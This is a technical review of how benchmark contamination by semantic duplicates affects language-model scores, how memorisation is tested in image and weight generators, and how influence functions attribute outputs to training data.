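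Some pairs are clearly equivalent. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the corpus has the same exercise in Chinese. Other pairs are debatable. Another MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but the first requires replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1. A model that works out this substitution has generalized to some extent.

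Under the instructions for the final grading step, a training problem counts as a match if it provides "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem, even if learning to solve one would not be enough to solve the other. So it is safer to read the 76% as the share of CodeForces problems for which the training data contains a problem with a closely related algorithm. The share with paraphrases or copies in the data would be lower.

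Filters that compare strings are poorly suited to catching most of these pairs, and developers seem to use little else. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what nine model releases disclose about removing test items from training data. Every method the developers name compares strings. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

Filters can miss exact copies too. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 contains exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, and at least 70% of its puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger.

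### Training a model on the duplicates

To test how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a second benchmark from a similar field, where a shallow gain would not appear.

Their clearest case is a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR. Each story comes from a logic tree that specifies the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could generate a new story from the same tree, or change the branches about the innocent suspect without changing the solution. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

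| Benchmark and training data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | 66.0 (both halves) | | 28.3 (TrueDetective) |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before training | 36.9 (both halves) | | 50.1 (ARC Challenge) |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
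| MBPP, before training | 46.4 (both halves) | | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The researchers also trained the model on non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were similar to those of the test items. Accuracy then stayed between 65% and 69%, so loose resemblance to the benchmark does not explain the gain.

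This comparison leaves open whether new MuSR mysteries that duplicated no test item would have helped just as much. The similar texts were not mysteries of this kind, because Olmo 3's corpus contains no problems like those in MuSR. The result on the other half suggests that new mysteries would have helped as much, because the training data held no duplicates of those items either. The model apparently learned how to solve this type of mystery, and it learned partly by imitating its teacher. Accuracy after training was only about 82% when the worked reasoning came from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0% on these mysteries, compared with 91.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

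Learning to solve a type of problem is generalization, and whether it is shallow depends on how far it extends. The evidence that it doesn't extend beyond MuSR is that the score on TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective stories, stayed flat. But TrueDetective may be too hard to show an improvement.

The pattern was different on ZebraLogic, where exact duplicates helped on both halves but paraphrases added only about 2 points on the half they duplicated and nothing on the other. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories (shapes instead of colours, for example), accuracy fell to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of many of these puzzles, which complicates the results. The second benchmark, ARC Challenge, is again a weak test because it consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help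 with those.

The MBPP result goes against shallow generalization. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 7 points on the half of MBPP that had not been duplicated, and by almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the standard error of that gain is around 5 points and part of it may be luck. The researchers suggest that their duplicates were varied and good enough to teach more general skills. They had asked Claude Opus 4.5 for several different solutions to each problem, with a comment above every line of code. Exact duplicates added almost 17 points on the half they copied but only about 2 on the other half, and they lowered the HumanEval score.

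These experiments used high concentrations of duplicates. For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test problem. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They trained three models on this mixture and compared them with models trained on clean data. The table shows percent accuracy after ten passes through the data, on the mysteries that had no duplicates in the mixture.

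| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 13 to 17 points on the mysteries they duplicated and 10 to 11 points on the others. For Olmo, exact copies did not raise scores on items that weren't copied, so in that case reworded copies damaged the benchmark more.

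The gains depend on the amount of training. After five passes, the contaminated Olmo model was no better than the clean one on the unduplicated mysteries. The clean model then fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass, and this drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. The number of duplicates per problem is also realistic mainly for benchmarks like MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common. For CodeForces, the search found only a few duplicates per problem.

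### How much of a score is shallow?

Even in these experiments, the share of the score that came from duplicates depends on whether one measures from zero or from chance. The contaminated Olmo model scored 62.4% on the unduplicated mysteries, and 11.4 of those points, or about 18% of the score, came from the duplicates. But each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. The clean model scored barely more than that, and the duplicates account for about nine-tenths of the contaminated model's score above chance. For the two Qwen models, they account for about half. Calling all of this gain shallow also requires accepting TrueDetective as an adequate test of wider ability.

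The closest thing to an estimate of how much duplicates raised a published score comes from Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic. The model scored 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They think exact copies in the reinforcement learning data likely caused the second. If they are right, those copies contributed 4.5 of the 32.9 points, or about 14%, though reinforcement learning might have produced some of that gain without them.

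The search alone cannot provide such an estimate for MBPP or CodeForces. It found duplicates for 76% of the problems, but a model may be able to solve many of those without the duplicates, so 76% of the score does not necessarily depend on them. Comparing problems with and without duplicates doesn't settle the question either, because MBPP has no problems without duplicates and the two groups in CodeForces may differ in difficulty. A direct answer would require removing the duplicates and retraining the model. Retraining on a whole pre-training corpus is very expensive, and removing the duplicates thoroughly is hard when the search misses some of them.

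The experiments justify caution about a difference of around ten points between two models whose training data may contain different numbers of duplicates, but not subtracting ten points from every benchmark score. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They say that benchmark gains are confounded and partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

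## Nearest neighbours of generated images

Analysts can't search images by matching words, so they convert each image into a list of numbers, measure the distance from a generated image to every training image, and inspect the nearest ones. The result depends on how they convert the images and on the baseline they compare the distances with, since even a new photograph has a nearest neighbour in the training data.

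### Pixels and embeddings

The simplest choice is the pixel values themselves. If images x and y have n values each, the Euclidean distance between them is

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).

This formula compares each pixel with the pixel in the same position, so a small shift can change the distance a great deal. If a 28-by-28 image of alternating black (0) and white (1) columns moves one pixel sideways, all 784 pixels switch colour, and the distance from the original is √784 = 28. A plain grey image differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance is 14, and a pixel search would rank it above the shifted copy.

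*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes an experiment that cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each photograph, then shifted the window one pixel down and one pixel to the right. The pictures looked almost the same, but their nearest neighbours changed. The paper adds that such changes become more likely as the dataset grows, and that a model could pass a nearest-neighbour check by storing slightly transformed training images. It recommends using distance measures that are closer to human perception and showing more than one neighbour.

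Embeddings are less sensitive to shifts and crops, but which images they place close together depends on how they were trained. Majhi and Bagchi used both pixels and embeddings to test Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, with prompts known to trigger copies of 61 training images. Pixel distance found copies of only 5 of the 61. With SSCD, an embedding designed to detect altered copies, at least one output had a similarity above 0.5 to the original for 39 of the 61. The model mostly reproduced the images' layout, which a pixel comparison can easily miss. Among 2,365 outputs from ordinary captions, only one was that similar under SSCD to the training image its caption came from.

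### The ratio test

Choosing one distance threshold for a whole dataset is hard because photographs of clear sky are all close to each other, while a photograph of a crowded market may be far from everything else. The ratio test addresses this by comparing an output's distance to its nearest training image, d₁, with its distance to the second nearest, d₂. If d₁ is much smaller than d₂, the output is probably a copy of the nearest image.

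*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda et al., 2026) flags an output when 1.82 × d₁ < d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. An output 10 units from its nearest training image and 40 from the next is flagged, because 18.2 is less than 40. But if the training set also contains a second copy of the nearest image, saved with different compression and 11 units from the output, d₂ falls to 11 and the output passes. If the two copies are identical and the model reproduces them perfectly, both distances are zero and the output still passes, because 0 is not less than 0. The test is therefore weakest for duplicated images, which models also tend to memorize most readily.

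Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore removed duplicates before running the test. They had good reason to check for copying because their method trains an image generator to favour the most characteristic images of each class. At their settings, only about 30,000 ImageNet training images kept any weight at a given strength of this preference. They measured distances in the compressed representation the generator works with, and deleted training images within 35 units of another. The test then flagged fewer than 0.05% of outputs.

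The remaining training images are all more than 35 units apart. If an output lies within 12.4 units of one of them, every other remaining image must be at least 22.6 units from the output, which is enough for the test to flag it. This result therefore implies that fewer than 0.05% of outputs were that close to any remaining image. But the test could miss an exact copy of a deleted image. If the deleted image was 30 units from the one that was kept and 50 units from the next closest, the test would not flag the copy, because 1.82 × 30 is 54.6, which is more than 50. Grouping duplicates instead of deleting them would avoid this problem, because the test could then compare the distance to the closest member of the nearest group with the distance to the closest image outside that group.

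Some outputs pass the ratio test but are neither copies nor good new images. Random noise is about equally far from every training image, so d₁ and d₂ are nearly the same. An even blend of two training images is also equally far from both. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore say that low ratios "do not by themselves establish generalization".

### What to compare the distance with

The distance between generated images and the training set is informative when we know how close new, real images come to that set. In the CLIP comparison in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, the generator's outputs scored 0.850 and held-out photographs scored 0.890. A generator that matched the real distribution perfectly would score about the same as the photographs, so the gap suggests that the outputs differ from real images in some way.

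The same comparison includes outputs from SiT, an older image generator, at two levels of guidance, a setting that pushes an output towards the requested class. SiT's average CLIP similarity to the training set was 0.845 without guidance and 0.870 at a guidance of 1.5. Guidance changes how the model produces images but not what it has stored. Falkiewicz and colleagues also measured SiT's Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. It was 9.55 without guidance and 2.04 at 1.5, so the outputs that looked more novel by CLIP similarity matched real photographs less well. Guidance also makes images more typical of their class, which may account for some of the increase in similarity.

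The new generator scores well on the same quality measure, at 1.54, but other measures are less favourable. Its precision, an estimate of the share of outputs that fall within the range of real images, is 0.79. On a version of the distance that uses a different embedding, where lower is again better, it scored 143.4 at the guidance level used in the CLIP comparison and 96.5 at a higher level. Slightly unrealistic or atypical outputs could therefore explain at least part of the gap. Scoring below the held-out photographs is thus no better evidence of novelty than matching them.

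A held-out set also needs to be the same size as the training set it is compared with. In *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) trained two diffusion models on tables of 20 brain measurements per person. For each generated record, they divided the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the nearest held-out record, so a ratio below 1 means the training record is closer. They had used 80% of the records for training, so even a generator that had not memorized any records would produce ratios below 1 about 80% of the time, because there are more training records to be close to. They corrected for this by cutting the training set down to the size of the held-out set, with the same balance of age and sex. The ratio was then below 1 for 49.8% of records from one model and 50.0% from the other, close to the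 50% expected without copying.

The correction makes the test less sensitive because it discards about three-quarters of the training records. If a model copied every output, only a quarter of the copies would have their source in the reduced set. The rest would be equally likely to be closer to either set, so the ratio would be below 1 in 62.5% of cases. If the model copied 4% of its outputs, the ratio would be below 1 in 50.5% of cases. Heavy copying would also produce a visible cluster of ratios near zero, but a small amount of copying could go unnoticed. Repeating the comparison with different subsets of the training records would make the check more thorough.

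Another way to catch occasional copying is to look at the smallest distances instead of the average. *PRIVET* (2025) fits an extreme value distribution, a standard model of the largest or smallest values in a sample, to the distances between training items and their nearest neighbours. Generated items that are closer to training items than this distribution predicts are evidence of leakage, even if most of the model's outputs match the data poorly. The paper warns that a good score does not rule out leakage, because the result depends on the chosen representation and distance.

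### Testing for copying by swapping labels

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) points out that many standard quality scores cannot detect copying, even when a generator only outputs a random selection of its training set. The paper's test measures the distance from each generated item to the nearest training item, does the same for held-out items, and ranks all the distances together. The test reports copying if the generated items tend to be closer to the training data than the held-out items are.

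Majhi and Bagchi show that a generator can fail this test without having used the training set. In their example, each data point is ten numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. There are 200 training points and 200 held-out points, which are on average 2.14 from the nearest training point. Three generators draw points from their own bell curves without using the training data. A fourth generator copies 20% of its points from the training set and adds a little noise.

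| Generator | Mean distance to nearest training point | Score on the 2020 test | p-value on the label-swapping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Spread of 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Spread of 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Spread of 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

A score well below zero on the 2020 test indicates copying. The generator with a spread of 0.7 does not copy, but it gets a more extreme score than the one that does, because it puts its points near the centre, where real points of every kind are close by. An image generator that produces only very typical images could trigger a false alarm for the same reason.

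The example also shows how poor outputs can hide copying. If the generator with a spread of 1.3 replaced a fifth of its points with exact copies, its mean distance would fall from 2.69 to about 2.15, almost the same as for held-out data.

Majhi and Bagchi test whether the outputs are closer to the training images than to held-out images. Their test pools equal numbers of both and computes a statistic, such as the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. It then shuffles the "training" and "held-out" labels at random and recomputes the statistic, typically 199 times. If k of the 199 shuffled results are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/200. A generator that has not memorized anything may produce some kinds of image more often than others, but its outputs should be no closer on average to training images than to held-out images of the same kind.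 Blurry or overly typical outputs therefore do not cause false alarms. The false-alarm rate is exact if the held-out images were chosen at random from the same collection as the training images.

The researchers tried several tests on 16 small diffusion models and 13 image generators of older types. They trained the generators on between 50 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and generated 500 images with each diffusion model. They counted a generated image as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

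Copying fell quickly as the training set grew. Of 500 outputs, 483 were copies when the model had 100 training images, 401 when it had 200 and 103 when it had 500. Two models with 1,000 images made 2 and 6 copies, and models with 2,000 or more made none in the runs for which the paper lists counts. Training a 1,000-image model for three times as long raised the count to 24. The researchers set that borderline model aside. Of the other 28 models, four made copies at least a fifth of the time, and 24 made six copies at most.

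| Test | Flagged among the 4 that copy | Flagged among the 24 others |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 test as its makers read it | 4 | 10 |
| 2020 statistic with label swapping | 4 | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearest to a training image, with label swapping | 4 | 7 |
| Number of near-copies, with label swapping | 4 | 0 |

At the 5% error level used, we would expect about one false alarm among 24 generators, so the ten from the 2020 test are far too many.

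The seven in the third row need a different explanation, because label swapping is valid for any statistic. Those generators' outputs really are slightly closer, on average, to training images than to held-out ones, although almost none of them is a copy. This is overfitting, meaning that the model has adapted to the particular images it trained on and not only to the wider population they came from. Copying instead means that an individual output reproduces an individual training image.

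Counting near-copies is an appropriate test of whether a generator reveals its training images, but it is not enough to establish whether the generator generalizes, because it cannot detect overfitting. The average preference for training images is similar to what Kaiser and Kollmann call structural memorization.

Counting near-copies also detects copying more sensitively than measuring the share of outputs nearest to a training image. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 outputs from a model that copies nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of training images. The count detected the copying in every trial with 10 copies, while the share required about 50. With 5 copies, or 1% of outputs, the count missed the copying in some trials. A model that copies one output in 10,000 would usually produce no copies in a sample of 500.

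The number of copies also differs from the number of training images copied. The model trained on 200 images made 401 copies, but of only 128 different images. Majhi and Bagchi's preferred statistic estimates the second number by drawing a small ball around every output and every training image and counting the separate places where they overlap, so several copies of one image count once. The estimate for that model was 116. A second model, trained on the same 200 images from a different random starting point, copied 109 of the same images as the first. The overlap expected by chance was 83, so some images appear easier to memorize than others.

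### Copying in a large image model

Researchers do not have a random set of held-out images for a model like Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi tested individual images instead. They measured how similar the model's outputs were to each of the 61 training images it is known to reproduce.

One baseline test checks whether an output is closer to its supposed source than to random images. It worked badly, reporting copying for 596 of the 2,365 ordinary training images that served as controls. An output made from the caption "a red bicycle by a wall" will resemble the training photograph with that caption more than it resembles a random photograph, even if the model never memorized the training photograph.

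The researchers therefore compared each image with controls from 300 other captions, measuring each control output against the training image that belongs to its caption. Using the median similarity of the outputs for each image, they confirmed 36 of the 61 as copied, at a false discovery rate of 5% (the expected share of wrong results among those reported). Using the highest similarity instead, they confirmed about 46. The median misses images that the model copies only occasionally.

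The difference also affects whether a fix for copying seems to work. One method changes the numerical representation of the prompt to discourage memorized outputs. The median-based test then confirmed none of the 36 images. But for 9 to 21 of the 61 images, depending on the strength of the change, at least one output still had a similarity above 0.5.

A search can also fail because it compares outputs with the wrong training image. For Stable Diffusion 2, a later model, the researchers used captions to match prompts to 164 likely source images. When they compared the outputs for each prompt only with its matched image, they confirmed no cases of copying. Yet 1,184 of 1,576 outputs had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164. Many of these were product photographs, including 65 pictures of the same room with different floors. The model had memorized the room, and a prompt for one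 floor could produce the room with a different floor.

### Images assembled from training patches

All these tests compare whole images, so they could miss a model that takes different parts of an output from different training images. *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) argues that some diffusion models do roughly this.

Their theory starts from the ideal denoiser, which compares a noisy image with every training image and moves it towards an average that gives the closest matches the most weight. As the noise decreases, one training image comes to dominate the average, so the final output is a copy of that image. A convolutional network cannot follow this procedure because it computes each pixel from a limited window around that pixel and applies the same rule everywhere in the image.

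Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding window with windows of the same size from any position in the training images. Different regions of the output can then move towards different training images. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the patches have to match where they meet. The result is a mosaic of training patches that can be new as a whole, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the image.

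The theory predicts individual generated images from the training set, without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional models and compared the results pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets of small images, the median r² was about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction. For a model with self-attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence each other, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps the patches fit together into a coherent object.

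In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) question the role of the convolutional design. They find that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, also relies mostly on nearby pixels. They conclude that this reliance comes from the strong correlation between nearby pixels in the images. If so, other types of network may also build images from local information. Neither result shows that large text-to-image models assemble their outputs from patches, and the weaker prediction for the model with attention suggests that patches are not the whole explanation.

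Nearest-neighbour tests can hardly detect such mosaics. Suppose that all training images are the same distance D from each other and that their differences are spread evenly over the picture. An output that takes its left half from one image and its right half from another is 0.71 D from each. An output made of 16 equal patches from 16 different images is 0.97 D from each of them, which is nearly as far as an unrelated image would be, even though every pixel is copied. Both outputs would pass the ratio test because each is equally far from its nearest neighbours, and neither would be close enough to any training image to count as a near-copy.

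Searching for patches instead of whole images would find these sources, but a small enough patch of sky or skin will match something in any large collection, just as a short run of words will in text. One would need to check whether training patches reconstruct the generated images better than they reconstruct held-out photographs.

### Generated network weights

The same tests apply to generators of things other than images. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied four methods that generate neural network weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. Each method learns from a collection of trained networks and then produces new weights without ordinary training. The generated networks often perform well, which could mean that the generator has learned what makes a network work or that it has stored some working networks.

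Distances between weights have a similar problem to distances between shifted images. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each generated network with every possible reordering of the training networks when testing a method that had used such reorderings in training.

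For three of the four methods, the generated networks were much closer to a training network than the training networks were to each other. One of these methods, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each represent a three-dimensional shape. No two of its training networks were within 50 units of each other, but 94.4% of its outputs were within 10 units of a training network. The generated networks also behaved like their nearest training networks. The shapes were almost identical, apart from small details such as the edges of an aeroplane's wings, and networks that classify images had nearly the same boundaries between classes.

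Small differences in weights could still be useful if they changed behaviour without reducing quality. A test of this compared the generated networks with copies of the training networks that had random noise added. A classifier counted as more novel the less its mistakes overlapped with those of any training network, and a shape counted as more novel the farther it was from the training shapes. At the same level of novelty, the noisy copies generally performed about as well as the generated networks, and sometimes better, so the three methods offered no clear advantage over adding noise.

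The experiments also show that poor outputs can look novel when judged by distance alone. When layers were removed from a generator called G.pt, the average distance between its outputs and the nearest training network rose from 2.25 to 3.70, while the outputs' accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%. The training networks were 3.64 apart on the same measure, so by distance the less accurate outputs looked as new as separately trained networks.

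The fourth method, p-diff, passed both the distance comparison and the comparison with noise. Its outputs were more accurate than the training networks, and farther from them than the training networks were from each other. However, all 300 training networks came from consecutive steps of a single training run, so they were unusually close together. The generated weights clustered around the average of the training weights, and averaging the weights of similar networks is known to improve accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the weights of 16 randomly chosen training networks, the result had about the same accuracy and novelty as p-diff's outputs.

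## How influence functions trace an output to training data

Data attribution methods score training items by how much they contributed to an output, whether or not the items resemble it. Most of these methods start from the question of what the model would do if its developers had trained it without a given item.

The direct way to measure a training item's effect on an output is to delete the item, retrain the model and compare. Training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so a single comparison is not enough. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of this kind on GPT-2 small, a language model with about 125 million parameters. The researchers tested 50 passages from a dataset of only 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full dataset and one without each of the 50 passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Nobody can do this for every document in a web-scale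 corpus, so an influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model.

### The formula, step by step

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full. Suppose there are n training items z₁ to zₙ, and let θ stand for the model's parameters. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts item z. Training looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss:

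θ* = argmin (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

First, give one item z a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters now depend on ε:

θ(ε) = argmin [(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)].

Setting ε to 0 leaves the training objective unchanged, while setting it to −1/n makes the extra term cancel the item's share of the average loss, which amounts to deleting the item from the training data.

Next, work out how the parameters move as ε moves away from zero. At the lowest point of the loss its slope is zero, so

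(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the parameters move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

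Deleting the item means setting ε to −1/n, so the parameters change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Finally, let φ(θ) be whatever we want to explain, such as the loss on a particular answer. Its gradient ∇φ converts the change in parameters into a change in φ:

change in φ ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add the products. If φ is the loss on an answer, a positive result means that deleting the item would make the answer less likely, so the item supported the answer.

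A simple example is a model that consists of one number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 4. The gradient for the item 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and ∇φ is also 1 because the output is θ itself. The formula predicts that deleting 10 will change the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

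The estimate is too small because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, whereas deleting one of four items also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives the correct −2. With a million items, this error would be negligible for a single deletion, but it grows when we delete a group. Deleting both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the separate estimates, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25, half the true change.

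### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of GPT-2 small would have about 16 quadrillion entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Practical methods replace it with something simpler. Many also use a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are.

Gradient similarity scores a training item by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the output. This takes little compute, but without the Hessian the score ignores curvature, so a direction in which almost every document pushes the model counts as much as one that only a few documents affect.

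*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and scales down the directions in which they are usually large. It gives extra weight to the gradients of the test questions in this step, so that a phrase all the questions share ("is located in the following country") has less effect on the ranking. It also rescales every gradient to length 1, because long documents with large gradients would otherwise dominate. The resulting score can rank documents, but it no longer predicts how much an output would change. Even compressed, the gradients for the 365 million passages of the web corpus C4 took up 87 terabytes.

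K-FAC stays closer to the original formula. It treats each layer separately and ignores curvature that involves two layers. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC assumes these two factors are statistically independent and stores a small table for each. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two tables have about 10 million in total. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct K-FAC's estimate of how strong the curvature is in each direction. Researchers have also used EK-FAC to trace answers to mathematical questions back to training data. The correction may not be worth the extra computation. On four grammatical tests, Sindlinger and colleagues found that an average of 56.1% of the top ten items were relevant with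 the correction and 55.9% without it.

### What the estimates measure in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested how this affects the estimates. They trained a model, retrained it 20 times with a different random example deleted each time, and compared the real changes in test loss with the estimated ones. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions, the two agreed well. For five kinds of network that classify handwritten digits, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

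The estimates did match the effect of raising the finished network's loss on one training example while penalizing any change to its other predictions or its parameters. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function, and its correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.81 and 0.99 for the same five networks. An influence function thus describes the effect of a small edit to the finished model fairly accurately, but this can be very different from the effect of training a new model without the example.

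Three things account for most of the difference between influence estimates and retraining. Influence functions start from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Practitioners also add a damping term so that they can invert the Hessian, and this term keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Finally, if the network had not finished learning, retraining it includes the effect of training for longer. The error from assuming that effects are proportional to ε was much smaller, although it rose sharply when the researchers deleted more examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the edited model as its target when it applies the method to language models.

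The parameters of a finished model do not record how training produced them, which is a further problem for someone who has only downloaded the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such a person can measure only how sensitive the model is to an item now. Their standard is to train the model a little further, with and without the item, and compare the results. Gradient similarity approximated this well at first but got worse as the further training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best. A low score may therefore mean either that the item never mattered or that the model learned everything in it long ago.

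### Methods that follow the training run

Another approach is to differentiate through training itself. Each training step computes new parameters from the old ones and a batch of data, so we can apply the chain rule across all the steps to calculate how the final output depends on the weight given to each training item. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that this does not require training to have converged.

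Differentiating through every training step takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which reduces the computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. SOURCE worked especially well for networks that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. However, it misses how the gradients and the Hessian change within a segment, and it needs records from the training run that outsiders rarely have.

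*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random seed, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

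Reaching this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the computation must be repeated for each new output. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Standard procedures often do not, so the researchers sometimes had to modify them. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, a single run of MAGIC yields predictions for every possible subset of the data, because MAGIC adds up the effects of the individual items. But the sum is a straight-line approximation, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that it became less accurate as the deleted share rose to 20%.

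Random deletion is also a weak test when the data contains duplicates. If a fact appears in 100 documents, deleting a random 1% of the data removes about one of them. A method can pass this test without being able to predict the effect of deleting all 100.

### Why duplicates hide each other's influence

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability equal to the share of relevant training items that support it. If the training data contains 100 copies of a statement that supports the answer and one item that contradicts it, the probability is 100/101, or about 0.9901.

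| Deleted items | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9901 |
| One supporting copy | 0.9900 |
| All 100 supporting copies | 0 |
| The contrary item | 1 |

Each copy has almost no influence, because 99 others remain when we delete it. The individual effects add up to about 0.01, but deleting the whole group lowers the probability by 0.99. A ranking by size of effect would put the contrary item first, since deleting it changes the probability 100 times as much as deleting any one copy. So even if no single document has much influence on an answer, the answer may depend entirely on the documents as a group.

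*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes an error in the other direction, in which summing individual scores exaggerates the effect of adding a group of near-duplicates to the data. If the counting model starts with only the contrary item, the first supporting copy raises the probability from 0 to 0.5, while the hundredth adds about 0.0001. Multiplying the first copy's effect by 100 would give an increase of 50, which is impossible for a probability. The paper adds a term for how much the effects of two items overlap. Across six combinations of dataset and model, this predicted the results of deleting groups and retraining much better than earlier influence methods did.

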